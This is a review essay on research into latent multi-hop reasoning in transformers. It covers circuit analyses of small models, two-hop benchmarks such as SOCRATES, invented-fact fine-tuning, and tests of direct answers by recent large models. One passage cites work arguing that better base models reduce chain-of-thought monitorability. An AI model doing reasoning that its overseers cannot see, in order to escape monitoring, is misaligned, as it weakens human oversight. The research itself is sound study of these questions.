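Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, describe an early and unusually complete circuit for following a chain stated in the prompt. Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a random 16-node binary tree, then names a goal leaf and the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

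Writing the path down does little to spread the model's work across forward passes, because at each fork the model has to choose the branch that leads to the goal. This generally requires tracing the route up from the goal within a single forward pass. Writing the path from the goal upward instead would take only one lookup per node, and *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer is enough to do this.

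Suppose the tree contains the edges North America → United States, United States → Texas and Texas → Dallas. The root is North America and the goal is Dallas. (The real nodes are arbitrary numbers.) In layer 1, an attention head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of "Dallas" in the edge list now also holds "Texas". The same head copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. In layer 2, the last position attends to the edge that ends in Dallas and copies its start, Texas. Layer 3 does the same with Texas and gets United States, and layer 4 gets North America. The path is currently at North America, so the model writes "United States", the next node toward Dallas.

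Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this deduction heads and the whole procedure backward chaining. Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one level, so the model can climb up to five edges in one forward pass.

Results from linear probes support the copying in layer 1. The F1 score for reading both nodes of an edge from the position of its end node rose from 0.11 before that layer to 1.00 (the maximum) after it. The score for reading the goal from the last position rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

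For the climbing itself there is causal evidence. If the account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else in its output matters. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height. This method, causal scrubbing, measures how much of the model's performance survives:

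recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L is the prediction loss and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. A head that the model ignored would also pass this test, so the result needs support from evidence that the heads matter. The attention maps supply some of it, since in the published examples each head concentrates on the edge that backward chaining predicts. The weights of the layer-2 head follow the same matching rule, but the MLPs in between made later heads too hard to analyse this way.

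### When the path is longer than the network is deep

On longer paths, scrubbing still left the first four layers' contribution intact. But when Brinkmann and colleagues scrubbed the heads in layers 5 and 6, the model made confident mistakes, so those heads must do something else.

The model combines several searches. Some positions in the prompt, such as commas and nodes that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere, no longer hold anything the model needs, and it uses them as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At each one, the model picks another node and climbs from there, in parallel with the main search. Register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the model cannot use the goal to choose their starting nodes. The choice depends mostly on position. For example, the search at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf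 or has not appeared yet.

The last layers then join these partial paths. If the main search has climbed from the goal to node B, and a register token holds the path from B up to A, the last position can copy that path and move up several levels at once. This is a parallel algorithm, because every edge on the path still affects the answer. It is incomplete because it helps only if a register token happened to start from a useful node.

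A probe on the register positions after layer 4 recovered the expected stretches with an F1 score of 92.82%. To test whether the model uses these stretches, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at those positions with activations from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer paths. This is strong evidence that the model uses them, because the register tokens start to matter just when paths become too long for backward chaining from the goal to finish in the available layers.

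Even then, the model supplements the register tokens with a one-step lookahead. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node. For most inner nodes the two effects roughly cancel, while the scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree only fall. A child of the current node avoids the decrease because the heads skip the edge leading to it, and its score rises if it has children of its own. The model therefore favours children of the current node that are not leaves, whatever the goal is.

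This rule is a shortcut, but it suits the task. If the goal is several steps away, a child that is a leaf cannot be on the path, so the model is right to reject it. A long path also leaves few of the 16 nodes for side branches, so the child off the path is often a leaf. The rule doesn't help when both children have descendants.

The evidence for the lookahead is weaker than for the other two mechanisms. The F1 score of probes for the current node's children rose from 0 after layer 4 to 98.20 after layer 6, and the heads' direct effect on the output is consistent with a lookahead. But Brinkmann and colleagues did not disable the lookahead by itself, so how much it contributes to accuracy on long paths is unknown. They also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, although they had trained the model on shuffled lists.

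### From guessing to querying

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of lookup develops during training. Each prompt contains five two-hop chains with interleaved premises, followed by the subject of one chain, and the model must name the end of that chain. The model has three layers with one attention head each. Skipping all its MLPs barely changed its accuracy, so attention performs nearly all of the lookup.

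By about step 400, the model had learned to give roughly equal probability to the ends of all five chains. Around step 800, it abruptly learned to pick the right one almost every time.

A prompt with two chains shows the difference:

Dallas → Texas, Oakland → California, Texas → Austin, California → Sacramento. Dallas → ?

The names have no meaning to the network. In the table, the word before each arrow is the "parent" and the word after it is the "child".

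| Layer | Guessing | Sequential query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each child copies its parent | Each child copies its parent |
| 2 | Each child collects all earlier parents | The final "Dallas" finds the child that copied "Dallas" and picks up "Texas" |
| 3 | The final "Dallas" attends equally to all children | The final position finds the child that copied "Texas" and picks up "Austin" |
| Output | Austin or Sacramento, equally likely | Austin |

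In the guessing mechanism, each child raises its own score and lowers the score of every parent that came before it. Texas's score rises where Texas first appears, but falls at the positions of both Austin and Sacramento. Nothing lowers the scores of Austin or Sacramento, because neither is ever a parent. The model can therefore tell the answers from the bridge entities, but it cannot choose between the answers, because the "Dallas" in the question doesn't affect the scores.

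Guo and colleagues measured these votes with the logit lens. At step 400, the last-layer contribution of an end token raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered the logits of earlier bridge entities by 1.55. It barely changed the logits of bridge entities that came later in the prompt, so the model was using the prompt to determine which words were bridges.

The sequential query is a lookup path, and it needs k + 1 layers for k hops. Earlier theoretical work had proposed a faster, parallel method, in which the position of "Austin" receives the information that Texas came from Dallas, and the final token then matches "Dallas" directly. The number of layers this method needs grows only with the logarithm of k. With two hops, both methods fit into three layers, and the network learned the sequential one.

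To explain the sudden jump, Guo and colleagues simulated the sequential query with only three parameters. These are the strength of the copying in layer 1 (α), of the query in layer 2 (β) and of the query in layer 3 (γ). If M other positions compete for attention, a link with strength u puts a weight of S(u) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M) on the right position. The three links then depend on one another:

w₁ = S(α), w₂ = S(β w₁), w₃ = S(γ w₁ w₂),

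and w₃ sets the score of the correct answer. With 20 competitors, an untrained link has a weight of about 0.05. Increasing γ achieves almost nothing while w₁ and w₂ are that small, and increasing β achieves little while w₁ is. Progress is therefore slow until all three parameters take off together. In the simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped sharply, with no guessing stage.

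Guo and colleagues treat this simulation as causal evidence that the sequential query produces the jump. It shows that the mechanism could produce the jump alone, but because it simulates a simpler system rather than intervening on the transformer, it cannot rule out other contributions.

### Pretrained models before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B similar chains in English, such as a species that belongs to a genus that belongs to a family, mostly with invented names. The model did well with a single chain. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability of the correct answer, and the end of the distracting chain became about as likely as the correct answer. The small network had behaved the same way before its jump.

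They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. Afterwards it gave the right answer with high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. They had predicted this from the small model, since a sequential query works regardless of how many other chains are present. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned model no longer guesses, but it does not show whether the model uses the sequential query or the parallel algorithm. Both would generalise equally well, and they did not trace Llama's attention to check.

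With one distracting chain, three other base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, gave results close to Llama 2's. With more distracting chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better and OLMo did worse.

Pretrained models can do better than guess on some tasks of this kind. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that give rules ("A or B implies C", "D implies E"), facts ("A is true", "B is false") and a question (is C true?). The model has to write a minimal proof, which here begins "A is true". To produce the first "A", it must find the rule for C, find the facts that bear on the rule, and choose between them. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, interventions on attention heads revealed four groups that locate the relevant rule, move it, process the facts and make the decision. Both models went from question to rule to fact to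 decision before writing anything, despite the distracting clauses. The prompts keep rules and facts in separate sections, which may make each lookup easier than in Guo's interleaved chains.

Hong and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on longer versions of the problem and found that the role of layer 3 depends on the question. If the question concerns a simple chain, the answer can be decoded after layer 2 with over 97% accuracy, and layer 3 only passes it on. If the chain ends in an "and" or an "or", layer 3 attends again to the rules and facts. A single direction in the layer-2 output controls which of these layer 3 does. Subtracting that direction on questions about the simple chain made the model consistently give the right first word for the other chain.

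### Arithmetic with and without a fixed order

Chained arithmetic lets researchers test for heuristics more precisely, because a wrong method gives predictable errors. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on problems of up to five steps, such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?". Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number by addition or subtraction, modulo 23, and the model must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

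When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model correctly answered every problem type from training. It correctly answered 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. Activation patching showed that changing the first number affected the end of each step in turn, at successively deeper layers.

In a more specific test of what the model passes along, Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second result the same. For instance, they changed "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", both of which give d = 15. The effect of patching then faded after the second step, whereas it continued when the second result differed. So the later steps use the intermediate result and not the original numbers, which makes this a lookup path with d as the bridge.

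They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step is six tokens long, and the model lost the ability completely when the window was six tokens. Accuracy recovered rapidly once the window was long enough to include the previous step's result.

A model trained on shuffled premises did much worse. It was still perfect on two-step problems, but its accuracy was only about 40% on five-step problems, whatever the order of the test premises. The errors were concentrated in problems that subtract a variable, as in "b = 3 − a". The table gives the model's accuracy when the test premises were in order.

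| Steps | 0 variables subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Random guessing would give about 4%.

If no step subtracts a variable, the model can ignore the variables and add up the numbers with their written signs. In the problem above, c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, and shuffling the premises makes no difference because a sum does not depend on order. But if the second equation becomes b = 3 − a, the minus sign applies to the 6 and the 2, which are in another equation with no minus sign near them. The correct answer is then 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, while adding the numbers with their written signs gives 15. To get the right signs, a model must track which equation feeds into which, or compute a first.

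Subtracting a variable is not difficult in itself, since it only slightly affected the model trained on ordered premises, even on seven-step problems. Lin and colleagues also patched a larger, more accurate model trained on shuffled premises. Its answer depended only on the numbers and the output position when no variable was subtracted, but also on the position of the variable when one was.

This makes number-chaining a convincing explanation for the model's behaviour, but the paper's title is broader than its evidence. The ordered model does calculate step by step, although it doesn't have to track names because the value it needs always comes from the step before. More training data also reduced the failure. On five-step problems with four subtracted variables, the larger model went from 5% to 47% when Lin and colleagues gave it many more training problems. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with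 1.5 billion parameters reached between 40% and 69%, depending on the order of the premises, which is better than a model that only chained numbers could do.

Four large models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so length does not explain the drop. The pattern of errors suggests number-chaining, but Lin and colleagues did not test this by patching these models.

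### A two-hop question that 8B models fail

Guo's and Lin's small models were trained only on examples of the task. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested how much of this skill models learn from ordinary pretraining, and trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, almost all of them on one trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

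The test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years ("Ann was born in the year of 1987"), three link new people to those people ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"), and the last is left unfinished for the model to complete ("Bob was born in the year of"). A model that picks one of the three years at random is right 33.3% of the time.

Every type of model except the 8B transformers stayed within five points of that rate. The 8B transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu interleaved 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The same models answered at least 99% of questions about a directly stated birth year when there was no unrelated text, so their difficulty comes from the extra hop. Neither worked examples in the prompt nor different wordings helped noticeably.

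The prompt's layout should even make the task easier because the birth years come first. A model could look up 1987 when it reads "Ann" for the second time and store it there, leaving only one lookup for the question. Guo's guessing mechanism would produce scores near 33.3%, but Allen-Zhu did not examine the models' internals to check whether it was responsible.

The training recipe probably explains much of the failure. The architecture can handle the task, since Guo's three-layer transformer solves a harder version with five chains. In an earlier part of the same series, transformers with under 100 million parameters also learned multi-hop retrieval when their training data contained many examples of it. The new study used high-quality web text that language models had rewritten to make its facts easier to learn, but Allen-Zhu added no two-hop exercises. Training on this kind of text apparently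 does little to teach a model the second lookup.

The amount of training may matter too, because only the largest runs scored clearly above chance. But Llama 3.1 8B had about 15 times as many training tokens as those runs, and in Guo's tests it still came close to guessing between two chains. So training on more of the same text seems an unreliable fix for models of this size. The results are limited evidence about much larger models, which Allen-Zhu expects may well learn the skill.

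All 64 are also base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Allen-Zhu argues that such training comes too late to add a missing skill efficiently, and recommends mixing two-hop examples into pretraining from an early stage. This argument is based on earlier experiments with other skills, such as correcting errors in mathematical solutions. Guo's fine-tuning result suggests otherwise, since 1,000 prompts were enough to stop Llama 2 7B from guessing. But those prompts had the same form as the test questions, so the model may have learned only that format rather than a general ability to chain statements. Fine-tuning Allen-Zhu's transformers, whose weights are public, on one kind of two-hop statement and testing them on another would help show whether fine-tuning can teach the general ability.

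## Tests that rule out remembered answers in large models

When a question relies on facts from pretraining, researchers can't reassign the names as they can in a prompt, so a correct direct answer may come from a remembered association alone.

Yang and colleagues, who wrote the Scarlett Johansson question discussed earlier, measured how common this problem is in Compositional Celebrities, an older set of two-hop questions about famous people. For 85% of the questions, the subject and answer appeared together somewhere in Dolma, a public training corpus. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, and 21% even for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

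Researchers have tried to rule out remembered answers by filtering real questions, teaching models invented facts, and chaining real facts that people have little reason to mention together.

### Filtering real questions

To build a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database, for pairs of well-known facts that people rarely write about together. For instance, many texts give a scientist's year of birth and many name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for that year, but few connect the two. They left out subjects whose names reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington, and cases where another fact leads to the same answer. The second rule excludes the Scarlett Johansson question, because she was born in the country that hosted the 1984 Olympics.

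They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names. This left 7,232 questions, which they called SOCRATES.

A model can still guess from the relation alone, so they also asked each model the questions with the name replaced by "the person" or with the first fact removed. If the model still gave the right answer, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded replies that stated the bridge before the answer or listed several candidates. A model's score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which it knows both single facts.

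Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave the most correct direct answers, but they scored only 8.4% and 7.6%. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it scored 92.8%. Models almost never answered a question correctly without written steps but incorrectly with them.

Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types, but did not filter it or exclude guesses. The average direct score on this set was about three times as high. Some of the difference may come from easier facts, because a subject and answer that appear together are more likely to be famous. Still, a test without these controls can greatly overstate how well models combine facts.

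### Countries and years

The overall scores hide a large difference between types of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | GPT-4o, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The other 91 questions have a city or a university as the bridge. The bridge is a year in more than 96% of the dataset, so the overall score is close to the score for years. If the bridge had been a country in most of the questions, the same models would have appeared to combine facts well. However, the country result covers a narrow range of facts, since 123 of the 166 country questions ask for a national anthem.

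When models wrote out the steps, they scored similarly on both types. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years. This fits the results from small models trained on invented facts, which could use a fact as a second hop only if training had used it that way. Ordinary text often refers to a country through one of its people or institutions and then gives a fact about it, but it rarely refers to a year as someone's birth year and then names that year's Nobel laureate.

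Larger models did slightly better on direct answers. GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini on the questions both could be tested on, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps, so in 2024 it was reasonable to think that larger models alone would not close the gap.

Most developers keep their training data private, so Yang and colleagues could not be sure that their filter caught every shared document. The high scores for some question types persisted when they extended the search to the web through Google. For OLMo 7B, whose training data is public, they could check every training sequence. They tested 557 checkpoints and found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, and in 12 of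 those cases it had learned the single facts first. One question asked for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located (the Philippines). Even a fairly small pretrained model can therefore sometimes combine facts it never saw together.

### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts about fictional couples. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing, and the two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

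The dataset has 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models trained on the single facts and on the two-hop question, with both direct and step-by-step answers, so that they could learn the skill. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and Balesni and colleagues kept the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models learned the single facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. A model might still have made the right city slightly more likely without ranking it first, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the prediction loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. The loss was about the same for the correct answers as for randomly shuffled ones.

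They then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3 8B. If the only obstacle were that the network sometimes stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, about half the chains should work by luck. They enforced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the loss stayed close to chance. They also trained the model to make the bridge entity readable in layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for the test questions.

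The first repair's failure suggests that storing a fact in a late enough layer is not sufficient. The upper layers must also recognise Hay in the form that the lower layers produce. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers of their small model to do this when they repaired it.

### Facts learned together, and facts the model already knew

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions directly when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with the facts of ten other chains.

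Balesni and colleagues count the same-document result as a success at two-hop reasoning. But they suggest that seeing Russ and Showing in one document teaches the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". If so, the model is using a shortcut path, and the experiment shows how ordinary training text can create one. The result with facts in the prompt is better evidence of composition, because the model had no earlier chance to associate the names.

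In their last experiment, they invented only the first fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of about 20 facts, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about properties of that language that the model already knew, such as its creator. The fine-tuning included no two-hop questions.

Across 17 sets of facts and 63 kinds of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly. Writing down the intermediate answer ("Scala") first would probably not raise accuracy much above 65%, since the model would still need to recall the second fact. Its direct accuracy was a little under a third of that 65%.

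This result changed the paper's conclusion. An earlier version, *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), stated in its title that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The later version warns that such failures may come from artificial training setups.

Balesni and colleagues did not expect this success and do not explain it. One possible explanation comes from the results for small models, which could almost never use a fact as a second hop if they had seen it only on its own. The fact about Nadia is the first hop, and pretraining text may well have used the second, the creator of Scala, as the end of a longer chain, whereas no training text used Hay's birthplace that way.

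If this explanation is right, models should fail when the natural fact comes first and the invented one second. The 17 sets do not test this, because the invented fact always comes first. Balesni and colleagues therefore conclude more than the evidence supports when they say that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one is natural.

### Chaining facts that people rarely connect

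Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, returned to natural facts but combined them arbitrarily. Each question begins with a fact whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The second hop uses that number to look up a chemical element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. A third hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's birth year.

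Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids descriptions that are almost names. For example, "the 17th US president" appears so often with "Andrew Johnson" that a question about this president's birthday is closer to one hop than two. Greenblatt did not search training data for co-occurrences, so a few subjects and answers may have appeared together. But the combinations are so arbitrary that this is unlikely to explain much of a high score.

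The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens. The prompt format comes from an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, and includes a statement that the filler gives the model extra space to process the problem. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
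|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Only Gemini scored clearly above chance on three hops, and every model was at or near chance on four.

Filler gives the network more token positions at which to compute, but no more layers. It is the same for every question, so it contains no reasoning about the problem. It includes every bridge number up to 300, which could conceivably help a model look up the next fact. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain, because repeating the question several times worked about as well and doesn't list those numbers.

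Lack of knowledge does not explain the errors either. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the whole dataset correctly, and more than 95% at each number of hops. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, so it scored below 31% on two-hop questions.

### The workaround for Gemini

Google does not let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt therefore wrote the opening of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling, so that the model would continue with the answer instead of reasoning. Each prompt also included 20 solved examples, which made reasoning much less common. Greenblatt sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong.

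This method could distort the score in either direction. Prefilling puts the model in a situation unlike its training, which may lower its accuracy. But if Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not return that text, the score would be too high. Greenblatt puts the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%.

The estimate is probably sound. Hidden reasoning should have helped with four-hop questions too, yet Gemini stayed near chance on them. Gemini also had only 20 tokens for its reply, which left little room to reason, and raising this limit made little difference. Opus 4's result does not depend on the workaround.

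### Dependent steps are harder than independent ones

Greenblatt also compared chained questions with sums of separate facts. To add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death, a model can look up both numbers at once. If it must then name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it can do that last lookup only after adding the two numbers.

These examples come from a forecast by Leo Gao, who suggested in January 2023 that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the uranium sum right in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 always failed.

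On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was a sum and 7.3% when it had to turn the sum into an element. Gemini's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets draw on slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Models can retrieve several facts at once quite well, but have much more trouble when one lookup depends on another. The small transformers showed the same pattern, generalising better on comparisons than on chains.

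Models have far less trouble when the prompt contains the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, listing every possible input and its result. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 had the advantage of tidy tables and repetition, but its result shows that the poor scores of Allen-Zhu's smaller models on two-hop prompts are not due to a general limit of language models.

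### Models from later in 2026

Newer models appear to exceed the limits Greenblatt measured. In small, informal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly answered some questions that chain four or five facts, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, usually managed only two or three. The tests used too few questions to compare the results precisely with Gemini's scores, but they suggest that four hops is not a fixed limit.

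The improvement may be part of a broader trend. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles evidence that base models with better perplexity, meaning they predict text better, lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. This evidence covers tasks in general, so it does not show that better text prediction improves two-hop lookup.

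Astra's architecture may also help explain its longer chains. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, the design that let the small models of Zhang and colleagues use separately learned facts as second hops. But Astra probably also differs from earlier models in size and training, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which change mattered.

### Why the verdicts differ

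The three designs give very different impressions of the same ability, as the two-hop results below show.

| Facts | Model | Direct answers | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, filtered (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 92.8% |
| Both invented, learned separately (Balesni and colleagues) | Four models, up to GPT-4o | Chance | Well above chance |
| First invented, second real (Balesni and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | About 20% | – |
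| Real, arbitrary chains (Greenblatt) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 31% | Above 95% |
| Real, arbitrary chains (Greenblatt) | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | – |

The scores differ partly because the researchers calculate them differently. Yang and colleagues count only questions for which the model knows both facts, and they remove those it can guess. The other scores include questions the model fails because it doesn't know a fact, and Greenblatt's best results come from using filler tokens and solved examples.

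The choice of facts matters more. In SOCRATES, scores are above 80% for some kinds of facts and about 6% for others. Greenblatt found a smaller effect. With a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. How a model learned its facts also matters. Balesni and colleagues found that models answered at chance level when both facts were invented, but clearly succeeded when the second fact was natural.

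Models have also improved. Greenblatt's questions resemble the year questions in SOCRATES, because both use a number as the bridge and many ask for an award winner. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions and GPT-4o scored 5.7% on the year questions, so Greenblatt's newer set does not seem much easier. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on Greenblatt's set is therefore probably a real improvement on a type of question that the best models of 2024 almost always failed.

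The newer results supersede the older view that large models can combine natural facts directly only in a few favourable cases, such as those involving countries. They also weaken the idea that progress would come mainly from better written reasoning. Writing the steps down still helps a lot in the models that researchers have tested both with and without it. The newer results don't contradict the failure to combine two invented facts, since Greenblatt tested only natural ones.

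### Why accuracy cannot identify the circuit

Balesni and colleagues describe their result with Nadia and Scala as definitive evidence of latent reasoning because, they argue, no shortcut could produce it. The design rules out a memorised answer and an association between names that appeared together, but it does not rule out a direct link from subject to answer. Such a link formed in the one-layer model described earlier, even though the subject and answer never appeared in the same training example.

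Fine-tuning on Nadia's favourite language could move the model's vector for Nadia towards many things it associates with Scala, including its creator, Martin Odersky. The word "creator" in the question would then favour a person over a release year. The model could answer "Odersky" by adding these two influences, without first retrieving Scala. In the small models, this kind of link worked best when each subject had only one chain, and here the model learns only one fact about Nadia.

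Greenblatt's results are harder to explain this way. Many numbers are associated with Tesla, including his year of birth and his number of patents. A direct link from Tesla to radon would have to be stronger than the links to every element those other numbers might suggest. A lookup is the more plausible explanation, but the score does not show that one took place.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. The model may never have formed the bridge entity, formed it too late, or formed it in a way that later layers could not use. Good performance with written steps shows that the model knows the facts, but does not show which of these failures occurred. To find out whether 86 led to radon, a researcher would have to replace the network's internal representation of 86 with that of 79 and see whether the model answers gold.

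## Probing and patching large models for the intermediate entity

Researchers have looked for the bridge entity in large models' activations and tried to change it there to find out whether the models form it and use it. The 2024 studies used models that are now old, but later work is still testing the explanations those studies produced.

### Recall and use of the bridge

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named".

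The first-hop test used the logit-lens comparison described earlier, between "the singer of 'Superstition'" and a phrase that does not refer to Stevie Wonder. When the second phrase named a different song, the original phrase scored higher in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, at the best layer. When it changed the relation instead ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), the figures were 63% and 76%, where chance is 50%.

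For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model answer more as it would if the prompt named him. If p₂ is the model's output distribution for the two-hop prompt and p₁ is its distribution for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named", their consistency score is

C = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂),

where H is the cross-entropy. A higher C means that the two distributions agree better. Yang and colleagues moved the vector at the end of the phrase slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, and checked whether C rose too. At the best layer, it rose in 64% of cases in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

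Both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. The success rate varied widely by question type. When the prompt asked for a country's national anthem and identified the country by its president, both tests succeeded on 66% to 82% of prompts, depending on the model and the comparison phrase.

These percentages measure how often a change went in the expected direction, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. They show that the bridge often influences the answer, but not how much. The finding that the second hop did not improve is also probably out of date, because Gemini 3 Pro did much better on Greenblatt's chained questions than 2024 models did on similar ones.

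### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed a reason for the weak second hop. They built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. To remove shortcuts, they dropped every prompt that a model could answer without the song or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared prompts the model answered correctly with those it failed even though it knew both facts.

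Patchscopes decoded the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from an early layer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. On the correct prompts, the answer first appeared at the prompt's last token at layer 13.5.

Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the subject, seven layers at a time, and used two decoding methods to look for the bridge at the last token. In at least 78% of correctly answered prompts, one or more of these tests detected important information moving from the subject to the last token, mostly in the middle layers. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only the blocking test is causal.

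Biran and colleagues take these results as evidence of the simple lookup path described earlier. They argue that this path fails when the model identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact. Zhang and colleagues later confirmed this kind of failure in small transformers by training the missing facts into the upper layers.

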